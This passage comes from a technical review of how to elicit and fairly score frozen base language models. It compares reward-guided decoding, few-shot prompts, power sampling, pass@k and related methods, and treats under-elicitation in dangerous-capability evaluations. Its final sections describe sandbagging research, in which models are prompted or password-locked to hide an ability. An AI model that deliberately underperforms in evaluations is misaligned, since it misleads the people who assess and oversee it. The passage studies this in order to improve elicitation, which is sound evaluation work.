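Decoding with a random reward should be as accurate as direct decoding, so any gain would point to a flaw in the procedure. This test would be particularly informative for EBD because it would reveal any bias towards long responses that comes from the choice of cut points. The EBD paper does not include this test.

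An evaluator can also test the reward model alone. For GPQA, the evaluator would attach each of the four boxed letters to the question and record which one scores highest. This takes only 792 scores for 198 questions. If the reward model picked the right letter 40% of the time, a base model that guessed at random would reach nearly 40% under Best-of-16. For Math500, the evaluator would pair right and wrong solutions written by other models. The Skywork results on mathematics pairs are the closest available evidence, but they apply to EBD only if it used the Skywork models.

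Accuracy among valid answers fell with guidance for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, and reporting it takes no extra work. The comparison with unguided accuracy is fairest on questions that the model answers validly both with and without guidance.

Finally, an evaluator can repeat the test with several unrelated reward models. Huang and colleagues did this with Phi-3-Mini, a post-trained model, using Best-of-8,192. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unguided model.

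| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K, 6 on MMLU and 4 on MATH. If a frozen model scored 40% on MATH unguided, its guided score would be 41% with the weakest reward model and 57% with the strongest. Selecting from 8,192 responses gives the reward model far more influence than selecting from EBD's 16, so the spread for EBD would probably be smaller. Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, so they did not measure that spread.

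## Few-shot prompts and other ways to elicit a frozen base model

An evaluator can also elicit a base model without a reward model. Options include showing it worked examples, sampling from its most probable responses, giving it many attempts, and having a small post-trained model supply a few of the words. Some of these take far less compute than reward-guided decoding, and on one benchmark a fixed prompt has scored clearly higher than EBD.

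### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting is the usual way to test a base model. The evaluator puts several questions with their solutions before the real one, so the natural continuation is another solution in the same form. The only outside help comes from these examples, which show the model an answer format and a style of reasoning. They are the same for every question, so a program can process them once and reuse the result.

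Examples don't help every model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested eight base models with and without examples, counting a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K, eight examples raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 56.7% to 73.9% and Llama-3-70B from 90.8% to 95.4%. Four of the eight models did slightly worse with examples, including all three from the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the EBD tests, fell from 97.7% to 93.0%. But on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, examples raised its score from 52.1% to 72.4%.

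The Qwen results fit those of Liu and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on Math500 with the bare question than with four worked examples. Examples that show the format help less when a model already answers questions. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, seldom boxed its direct answers on Math500, and the obvious remedy is to give it examples that end in a box. These might well raise its score by more than the 2.6 points it gained from EBD, but Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

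### Prompts that imitate a chat assistant

For open-ended requests, the best-known prompt is URIAL, from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with polished answers. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, sets out numbered points and ends with a summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

The idea came from comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version. The researchers had the chat model write a response and checked how the base model ranked the chat model's token at each position. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and the two models differed most near the start of a response. These figures make the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always had the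 chat model's text to continue from. In a 200-token response, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and a few of those may determine whether the base model answers at all.

In the paper's own test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored responses from 1 to 5. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's score from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47. Mistral-7B with URIAL scored 4.63, higher than its official instruction-tuned version at 4.44. The prompt helped less with mathematics and code.

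*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, which EBD's developers also used. In the table below, the first two score columns come from Wang and colleagues and the last three from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Direct, temperature 1 | EBD | Greedy with repetition penalty, no examples | URIAL | Post-trained version |
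| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 3.7 | – | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 5.7 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | – | – | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | – | – | – |

On Llama-3-8B, the only model both papers tested, URIAL's three-example prompt scored about two points out of ten higher than EBD's guided decoding. URIAL needs one response per question, while EBD scores sixteen candidate responses. The size of the gap is uncertain because the papers may have used different judges or templates, but the reported gap is three times EBD's gain over direct decoding.

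Much of URIAL's score comes from its decoding settings. URIAL uses greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.1, only 0.2 below its score with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues found that temperature had the largest effect on the base model, and that even URIAL did noticeably worse at temperature 1. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 for both EBD and direct decoding. If Llama-3-8B behaves like Llama-3.1-8B, an evaluator could beat its EBD score by changing the temperature and repetition penalty.

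Zhao and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt to see why they help. On the first turn of each conversation, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.5 without examples and 7.0 with them. It scored 6.9 when the prompt included only the answers, so the model seems to learn mainly what an answer looks like. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.0, and using answers from a different type of task lowered it to 4.1.

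Adding examples helped until there were 10 to 30. A search for three good examples to add brought Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score to 7.8, compared with 8.3 for its post-trained version. However, the search chose examples by their effect on the MT-Bench score, so it partly fitted the prompt to the test.

### Sampling from the model's most probable responses

Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in October 2025, uses neither examples nor a second model. Its target is the power distribution:

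$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

Setting α above 1 shifts probability from less probable responses to more probable ones. Since $p(y)^\alpha=p(y)\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log p(y)}$, the result is a reward-tilted distribution in which the reward is the base model's own log-probability and β is α − 1. The usual setting, α = 4, corresponds to β = 3.

Power sampling resembles lowering the temperature to 1/α but gives a different distribution. Karan and Du show this with two-letter responses. (Their probabilities add up to 0.90, so the ones here differ slightly.) Suppose a model writes "ab" 44% of the time, and "ba" and "bb" 28% each.

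| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| ba | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 31% | 22% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable response *less* likely. At the first letter, the model prefers "b" by 56% to 44%, and a lower temperature strengthens that preference, although the probability behind "b" is split between two responses. The power distribution compares complete responses. Written as a rule for the next token, it is

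$$\pi_\alpha(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})^\alpha\,\zeta(y_{\le t}),\qquad \zeta(y_{\le t})=\sum_{y_{>t}}p(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})^\alpha$$

Low-temperature sampling keeps the first factor and leaves out ζ. ζ is large when one completion of the text so far has most of the probability. In the example, ζ is 1 after "a" and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "b". Computing ζ exactly is as infeasible as computing ψ, so Karan and Du approximate the target with Metropolis–Hastings. They add 192 tokens at a time and, after each addition, propose ten rewrites drawn at temperature 0.25.

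This procedure doesn't check whether an answer is right. The base model in the earlier example gives a wrong answer 8% of the time and the right one 2% of the time. If each answer is a single response and the continuations are 900 different texts with a probability of 0.1% each, then at α = 4 the continuations practically disappear, but 99.6% of responses are the wrong answer. Power sampling can therefore get a model to answer if its non-answers are spread over many different texts, but it improves accuracy only where right answers are more probable than wrong ones.

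On mathematics, code and science questions, this often seems to hold. Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on the MATH problems. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are:

| Method | Math500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
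| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the subject of the training, and within two questions on GPQA. It solved six more HumanEval problems than reinforcement learning did. Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain on Math500 and HumanEval and takes no extra compute. The direct scores call for some caution because the paper gives the same HumanEval and GPQA figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a different model, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

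The paper's largest gain, from 21.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, was for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a post-trained model. GRPO lowered that model's score to 13.4%, so beating GRPO in this case is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

The evidence on open-ended requests conflicts. Karan and Du report that power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score from 7.1 to 8.6, while Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the same model's score from 8.6 to 7.5. With 805 prompts and scores this low, either change could be mostly noise. The settings may also differ, since Karan and Du drew proposals at temperature 0.5 for this benchmark and Wang and colleagues apparently used 1. But power sampling lowered most of the open-ended scores in the EBD paper, and that wider pattern is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharpening by likelihood can make a model more prone to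 continue a prompt instead of answering it.

### Faster power samplers and the problem with voting

The original sampler is slow, partly because its rewrites have to come one after another. Three methods from 2026 reduce the delay:

- *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates the effect of ζ from short trial continuations and then writes the response in a single pass, which cuts latency by a factor of more than 10.
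- *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces Metropolis–Hastings with Sequential Monte Carlo and runs up to 17.6 times as fast as the original.
- Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, skip blocks in which the model was confident throughout and start their rewrites just before uncertain tokens. Their speed-up reaches 12.6 times.

The three speed-up factors are not directly comparable, because software alone can account for a large speed-up. To control for this, Guo and colleagues rebuilt the original sampler in the same fast framework as their own. The table compares the reported accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B with those of EBD and GRPO.

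| Method | Math500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| *Scalable Power Sampling* | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| *Power-SMC* | 71.6 | 68.3 | 31.3 |
| Guo and colleagues (rewriting only the current block) | 71.2 | 64.6 | 35.9 |
| EBD | 72.0 | 62.2 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On these three benchmarks, EBD has no clear advantage over methods that use no reward model. The differences on Math500 and GPQA are mostly within sampling error, and on HumanEval all three fast samplers score higher than EBD. Guo and colleagues report the best of four settings for each benchmark, which slightly inflates their figures. When they reran their method and the original on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight random seeds, the improvement on Math500 remained, but accuracy did not differ reliably on the other two benchmarks.

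Guo and colleagues' sampler, like EBD's pseudocode, omits a correction for unequal cut probabilities. They measured how restoring it would change the acceptance ratio on Math500 and found that the effect was usually small and averaged near zero, so such an omission can evidently be harmless. It is less likely to be harmless in EBD, because EBD's proposals, unlike theirs, change the length of the response.

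Power sampling can lower accuracy when an evaluator takes a majority vote over several responses. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) replaced eight ordinary samples with eight power samples and kept the majority vote. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

For example, suppose a model can reach the right answer by three different solutions, each with a probability of 12%. One wrong solution has a probability of 20%, and the remaining 44% is spread evenly over 44 solutions that each give a different wrong answer. The right answer leads the vote by 36% to 20%. At α = 3, the three right solutions have a combined weight of 3 × 0.12³ = 0.0052, and the leading wrong one has a weight of 0.2³ = 0.008. After normalisation, the right answer has a probability of 39% and the leading wrong answer 60%. A single response is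 now slightly more likely to be right, up from 36%, but a vote over many responses will almost always be wrong.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the same α affects some questions far more than others. At α = 4, if two responses differ by 1 in log-probability, their odds change by a factor of 20. If they differ by 10, the factor is about 10¹³. EBD partly avoids this by standardising the rewards for each prompt. Yang and colleagues instead rank the responses to each question by probability and weight them by rank, with little extra weight for the very top ranks. Their method reweights the votes of ordinary samples, so it needs no special sampler.

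### What a model can reach in many attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct, describes the base model's reach more directly than any search method. If the model solves a question with probability $c$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-c)^k$$

A question that the model solves 2% of the time has a pass@100 of 87%. To estimate the figure, an evaluator draws $n\ge k$ responses, counts the $m$ correct ones, and computes the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them:

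$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k uses the answer key to select among the model's samples, which gives the model more outside help than few-shot prompts or power sampling do. Like guided scores, pass@k is most informative for long answers, because they are hard to guess.

Researchers have used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Karan and Du cite studies in which base models overtook their reinforcement-trained versions at large *k*. In their own Math500 test, GRPO's pass@k leveled off as *k* grew. Power sampling beat GRPO at every *k* above 1 and matched the base model at the largest *k*. This suggests that much of GRPO's advantage at *k* = 1 comes from concentrating on solutions the base model could already reach. Pass@k would not reveal the voting problem. In the example with three right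 solutions, pass@8 rises from 97% to 98% at α = 3, even though the majority vote picks a wrong answer.

Munjal and colleagues used pass@20 to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. With eight examples on GSM8K, the larger base models were slightly ahead. The Llama-3-70B base model, for instance, scored 95.4%, and its tuned version scored 91.5%. Without examples, that base model led by almost 33 points. Base models also did better on MedCalc in six of eight pairs. Tuning helped small models on Math500, where it raised a 3B Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%.

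The comparison favours the base models because Munjal and colleagues sampled them differently from the tuned models. They drew repeated random samples from the tuned models but used chain-of-thought decoding for the base models. This method starts one response from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and continues greedily, which guarantees 20 different openings. A base model's opening often determines whether it answers. They leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

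Some of the gaps also look too large to be real. The 33-point lead implies that the tuned Llama-3-70B failed 42% of grade-school problems in all 20 attempts, yet it solved 91.5% when given examples. Errors in extracting its answers are a likelier explanation than poor arithmetic. On Math500, changing the grading program reduced Qwen3-14B's base-model lead from 10.8 points to 0.8. On MedCalc, the two widest gaps belong to base models from different developers whose scores are identical in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error. The results still support a narrower finding, that large base models come close to their tuned versions when they get many attempts and a decoder that varies the opening of each attempt.

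### Borrowing words from a small post-trained model

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small post-trained model to write a few words of the base model's response. The base model generates text greedily until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then writes one word, and the base model continues. The small model also determines when the response ends.

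The method relies on base models being uncertain where post-training would change their behaviour. When the Llama-2 70B base and chat models were compared on GSM8K, the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the chat model's choice fell outside the base model's top three. Most of the inserted words, such as "Great" or "So, let's", set the format or begin a new step.

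The table shows average accuracy on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, without task examples except in the URIAL column.

| Base model and helper | Base model alone | Helper alone | Base model with URIAL | Nudging | Large post-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B, 7B helper | 33.8 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 2B helper | 12.4 | 55.7 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
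| OLMo-7B, 1B helper | 28.9 | 31.3 | 16.2 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging roughly matched full post-training, with about 10% of the tokens coming from the helper. Nudging added about 15% to the running time of Llama-2-70B, compared with an increase of at least eightfold for EBD in its developers' tests. URIAL was less dependable here. It made OLMo-7B refuse harmless questions, and the model's average score fell below its score with no prompt.

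The "helper alone" column is a control that reward-guided evaluations lack. Gemma-2-27B gained 58 points from Nudging, but its 2B helper scored 55.7 alone, so only the last 15 points clearly required the base model. Pairs of models from different families give clearer evidence. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and a post-trained OLMo-7B scored 14.1%, but together they reached 43.3%, so the helper could not have supplied most of the correct answers. Fei and colleagues also found that using a larger base model made a big difference, while using a larger helper made little.

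Nudging is a more doubtful measure of a base model on multiple-choice questions. A base model guessing among four letters gives each a probability of about 25%, which is below the threshold, so the nudging model would choose the letter. A nudging model can thus write the answer itself, whereas a reward model can only select among answers that the base model wrote. Evaluators who use Nudging to measure a base model should check which model produced the scored token.

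### Brief fine-tuning, and prediction from comparisons

A short fine-tune changes the base model's weights, but generating answers afterwards takes little compute, and the compute used for training does not grow with the number of questions. In the EBD paper's Math500 tests of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning alone produced more boxed answers than EBD alone, but accuracy improved little until EBD was added.

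EBD and fine-tuning may also work well together. On GPQA, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17.3% for EBD without fine-tuning, 27.2% after fine-tuning on general instructions and 31.6% after fine-tuning on the mixed set. Only the last is clearly above guessing. They give no direct scores for the fine-tuned models on this benchmark, so the effect of EBD is unknown. The mixed set also contained school science questions, which may have taught the model relevant material.

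Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same data, using between 3 and 4,000 examples. With good examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn of a conversation. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and prompting with examples did worse than using none. For single questions, an evaluator can therefore get much of the benefit of a small fine-tune from a prompt, without changing the weights.

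RuDE, from Li and colleagues, tests whether a base model can tell a good response from a slightly worse one, instead of asking it for a full answer. The theory is that a model which can already recognise good responses will learn to produce them in post-training. For each pair, Gemini-3-Pro writes one response that meets every item on a checklist and another of similar length that fails between one and five chosen items. GPT-4.1 checks both and sends them back for correction if necessary. The set has 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Human reviewers checked 100 pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels.

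Across models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, the base model's accuracy on these pairs correlated above 0.90 with the instruction-tuned version's score on the corresponding open-ended benchmark. Li and colleagues also trained three base models with reinforcement learning on medical questions. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, followed by Qwen3-4B and then the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as RuDE had predicted. Three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the correlation is the better evidence. But it was measured across very different models, and the paper doesn't test the harder task of telling apart neighbouring checkpoints of one model.

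The format problem may still partly affect RuDE. Choosing at random between two responses gives 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% on the easiest pairs. With thousands of pairs, that gap is too large to be bad luck. One part of the paper describes a score that compares the probabilities the model gives to the two responses, in which case a result below 50% would mean that the model tends to prefer the worse one. But the experimental settings describe a prompt with two solved examples, options A and B, and a limit on output length, which suggests that the model had to write a letter. If so, the model probably lost some points by writing neither letter, and RuDE partly measures whether a base model can follow a few-shot prompt.

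## Comparing models and reporting scores under guided decoding

Developers often test base models to choose between them. For that purpose, the models' ranking matters more than the size of their scores, and the decoding procedure can change the ranking. On AlpacaEval, Wang and colleagues scored Olmo-3-7B at 14.6 and Qwen3-8B-Base at 8.8 under direct decoding. Under EBD, Qwen3-8B-Base led 44.5 to 28.2.

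### How often the order changes

Neither AlpacaEval result looks like sampling noise. With 805 prompts, the standard error of the gap between two models is roughly 1.6 points at the direct scores and 2.4 at the EBD scores, and each gap is more than three times its standard error. The reward model can't fully explain the reversal, because power sampling doesn't use one and also puts Qwen3-8B-Base ahead, by 29.2 to 12.7.

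Reversals are rare in this paper, though. Five models make ten pairs, so the six benchmarks give 60 comparisons. Relative to direct decoding, EBD reverses only three of them and power sampling reverses seven. One of EBD's three is the AlpacaEval case. The other two are on MT-Bench, Olmo-3 against Qwen3 and Llama-3-8B against Mistral-7B, and in both the direct scores differed by less than 0.2 points out of ten.

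The size of a lead changes more often. On Math500, Qwen2.5-7B beats Olmo-3-7B by 19.2 points under direct decoding and 20.0 under power sampling, but by only 1.6 points, or eight problems, under EBD. The models are close to tied under EBD when they get the same number of attempts, but not when they get the same amount of compute, since EBD took 6.7 times as long per question with Olmo-3-7B as with Qwen2.5-7B on the three benchmarks with checkable answers.

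Differences in how often the models give a usable answer can produce such changes. Suppose model A gives a valid answer to 40% of questions and is right on 80% of those, while model B answers 90% and is right on half. B wins by 45% to 32%. If guidance gets both models to answer 95% of questions and their answers stay as good as before, A wins by 76% to 47.5%. (In practice the extra answers may be worse than the original ones, as they seem to have been for Llama-3-8B on Math500.)

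Guided decoding brings its own source of instability, because the order can depend on the reward model. Wang and colleagues ran EBD on two sizes of Qwen2.5 with four sizes of reward model:

| Reward model | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 14B | WritingBench, 7B | WritingBench, 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B (default) | 62.2 | 56.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.7B | 47.0 | 51.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 4B | 52.4 | 53.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
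| 8B | 50.0 | 54.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

On HumanEval, the smaller base model wins by ten problems with the default reward model and loses with each of the other three. On WritingBench, the winner changes every time the reward model gets bigger. The HumanEval gaps are small enough to be noise, but a developer who ran only one reward model would not see that the winner changes with others.

### Which order is right

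Which ranking of base models to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing a model to post-train needs to know how the models will rank afterwards. Li and colleagues define a score as a good guide if the higher-scoring of any two base models also does better after the same post-training. To test guided decoding this way, a researcher would rank a set of base models by direct decoding, by few-shot prompting and by guided decoding, post-train them all with the same data and recipe, and see which ranking best matched their order after post-training.

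Nobody seems to have run this test. Wang and colleagues report correlations between each base model and its own post-trained version, question by question, but these don't show whether the models rank in the same order. Testing against the post-trained versions that developers have already released would take less work, but the order of those versions also reflects differences in how the developers post-trained them.

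The five models in the EBD paper would make a poor test set. Direct decoding and EBD agree on 57 of the 60 comparisons, so the results after post-training would nearly always support both procedures or neither. A useful test needs models with similar scores, such as neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. Developers also can't easily guess which of these models is better.

The two sizes of Qwen2.5 provide weak evidence that EBD's default reward model puts them in the wrong order. In Li and colleagues' medical training runs, the 14B model finished ahead of the 7B. EBD with its default reward model puts the 14B model ahead on GPQA, about level on Math500, and behind on HumanEval and WritingBench. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of models, and medical questions are a different task from code and essays.

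Results after post-training are a less direct check on what pre-training alone produced, since post-training can teach a model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones. Replication by another group would also help, because three of the EBD paper's eight authors list the Qwen team as an affiliation, and that team developed one of the two models in the AlpacaEval reversal.

### Starting scores that differ between papers

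The size of a gain also depends on the model's unguided score, which can differ between papers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues list unguided scores of 49.8% on Math500 and 32.9% on HumanEval, while Wang and colleagues list 55.8% and 41.5%. Both groups describe sampling at temperature 1 with a limit of 3,072 tokens.

The lower figures appear in several papers, including Karan and Du's, but they almost certainly come from a single measurement. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues took their baselines from *Scalable Power Sampling* instead of running them again, and the numbers match Karan and Du's exactly. If the identical HumanEval and GPQA scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were a copying error, these papers have repeated that error too.

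The choice of baseline changes the headline gains. On HumanEval, the SMC method gains 54.9 points over a baseline of 32.9%, but would gain 46.3 points over the higher baseline in the EBD paper. On GPQA, the EBD paper has the lower baseline. EBD gains 10.6 points over Wang and colleagues' own direct score of 22.2%, but would gain only 5.0 over Karan and Du's 27.8%.

Chance could explain the gap between the two HumanEval baselines, which is 14 problems, or about 1.6 standard errors. But Zhou and colleagues measured 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, and this is too far below Wang and colleagues' main figure to be chance (20 points, or more than six standard errors). Different prompts or answer-extraction rules are more likely causes, since Liu and colleagues raised a related model's score from 0% to 69% by changing only the prompt. An evaluator should therefore measure the baseline again, with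 the same prompt and code as the guided run.

### Which gains exceed sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, this is 3.1 points at an accuracy of 25% and 3.6 at 50%. For HumanEval's 164 problems, it is 3.9 points at 50%. A gain is the difference between two scores, and both contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

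$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

A common rule is to take a difference seriously when it is more than twice this size, because a difference that large occurs by chance only about 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to EBD's results for the five base models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gain needed near 50% accuracy | EBD over direct decoding | EBD over power sampling |
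| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 198 | 10.1 points | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.0 points | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Math500 | 500 | 6.3 points | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(Smaller gains can pass when both scores are near zero, which is how Llama-3-8B's 2.6 points on Math500 get through.)

On GPQA, only the gains of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B over direct decoding pass. Llama-3-8B goes from below chance to about chance, and Qwen2.5-7B's gain would fail with Karan and Du's baseline. On HumanEval, the gains of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B pass easily, Mistral-7B's narrowly fails, and Qwen3-8B-Base's also fails. The evidence that EBD beats power sampling is much weaker, and comes mostly from Olmo-3-7B, plus two models that solve fewer than 5% of Math500 problems.

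However, all 15 gains over direct decoding are positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, that would happen about once in 33,000 times. So there is little doubt that EBD raises scores on these benchmarks in general, even where the gain for a particular model is uncertain.

Compared with SMC that uses reward weights alone, adding the lookahead and repair steps produces gains that pass the same rule in five of six cases on Math500 and HumanEval, but in none of the three on GPQA.

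These calculations treat the two scores as independent, but both procedures answered the same questions, and a paired comparison is usually more sensitive. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the guided run gets right and $c$ the number that only the direct run gets right. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Qwen3-8B-Base solved 15 more HumanEval problems with EBD, a gain of 9.1 points. If guidance fixed 20 problems and broke 5, the standard error is 3.0 points and the gain is convincing. If it fixed 45 and broke 30, the standard error is 5.2 points and the gain could be luck. The published totals are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each problem to tell which case applies.

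### What a guided score can show

If a base model, a reward model and a search budget together reach 70% on a benchmark, the score is direct evidence about the combination, but not necessarily about the base model alone.

A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator draws 16 independent responses to a question and all of them are wrong. A model that answers correctly 17% of the time would still get all 16 wrong about once in 20 tries, so the result rules out only success rates above roughly that level. After 1,000 failures the limit falls to 0.3%, but it still applies only to that prompt and those sampling settings. If the evaluator saw only the response that the reward model picked, the limit is weaker, because the reward model may have rejected a correct answer.

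This asymmetry matters most when evaluators look for dangerous abilities, because a score that is too low can make a model seem safer than it is. They call this problem under-elicitation. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* quotes Anthropic's past admission that some of its evaluations had left out simple methods, including best-of-N and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic also said it believed the resulting gap was small.

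METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, publishes guidelines for approximating an AI agent's full potential. It has also outlined research that could inform a safety margin for later improvements that the evaluators did not find. METR (2024) wrote the guidelines for risks from autonomous systems but suggests that the advice on elicitation could help any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

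METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns of the opposite error, overestimating a model by wrongly treating its failures as spurious. Here, that would mean blaming the output format for failures caused by a lack of ability. For example, an evaluator who dismissed all of Llama-3-8B's unboxed Math500 responses as formatting problems might estimate its ability at near 50%, but its accuracy on boxed answers fell to 15% when EBD got it to box more answers.

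### Elicitation in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". The definition doesn't prescribe a method or require those capabilities to come from the model alone.

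According to a recital in the same text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, developers should take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, other software that people may combine with the model and the computing power available when it runs. A reward model is such software. Someone who wants to misuse a base model can download a reward model, so the pair's score is relevant to a risk assessment even if the reward model accounts for much of it. The same score could be misleading in research on what the base model learned in pre-training.

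The Code covers far more capable models than the 7B and 8B ones in these experiments. It also covers versions of those models with few or no safety mitigations, which could include base models. During development, it calls for lighter evaluations at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training compute, that don't have to meet its full standard of rigour. A guided evaluation of a checkpoint would fit this provision.

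Changes in ranking could also matter under the Code. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. AlpacaEval illustrates the problem, although it doesn't measure danger. Qwen3-8B-Base would pass such a comparison with Olmo-3-7B under direct decoding but fail it under EBD or power sampling. Under the Code, developers should leave a safety margin for measurement error, and weak elicitation is one source of that error.

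For full evaluations, the Commission's Code lists ways to show that a result is sound, including large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and power, disclosure of the settings, and repeated runs under different conditions, such as stronger or weaker prompts. The single-seed results for EBD would provide little of this evidence.

### Testing elicitation against a known ability

With an ordinary base model, nobody knows the true ability that elicitation is supposed to reveal. Researchers who study sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation, avoid this problem by hiding an ability they have already measured. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They prompted models to answer questions either honestly or badly, without changing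 the weights. They also used models that earlier researchers had trained to hide an ability, including "password-locked" models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. A good elicitation method should bring the score back towards the honest one.

The test is worth running because an evaluator who tries one method on one model can draw the wrong conclusion about others. On MMLU, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score under a sandbagging prompt from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. A password-locked Mistral model scored 58% with the examples and 28% with full fine-tuning. A version trained differently to hide the ability scored 27% with the examples and 58% with fine-tuning.

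Niyigaba and colleagues did not test reward-guided decoding, and neither the EBD paper nor the SMC paper includes a comparable experiment. An evaluator could adapt the experiment to base models by training a model to answer questions when the prompt contains a password and to continue the text otherwise. The evaluator would then run guided decoding without the password and compare the score with the model's known score with the password.

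The experiment would need a second model that never learned the material. Suppose the first model's known ability is 70% and it scores 65% with guidance, which looks like successful elicitation. If guidance also lifts the second model from 25% to 60%, most of the apparent recovery came from the reward model.

### What to report

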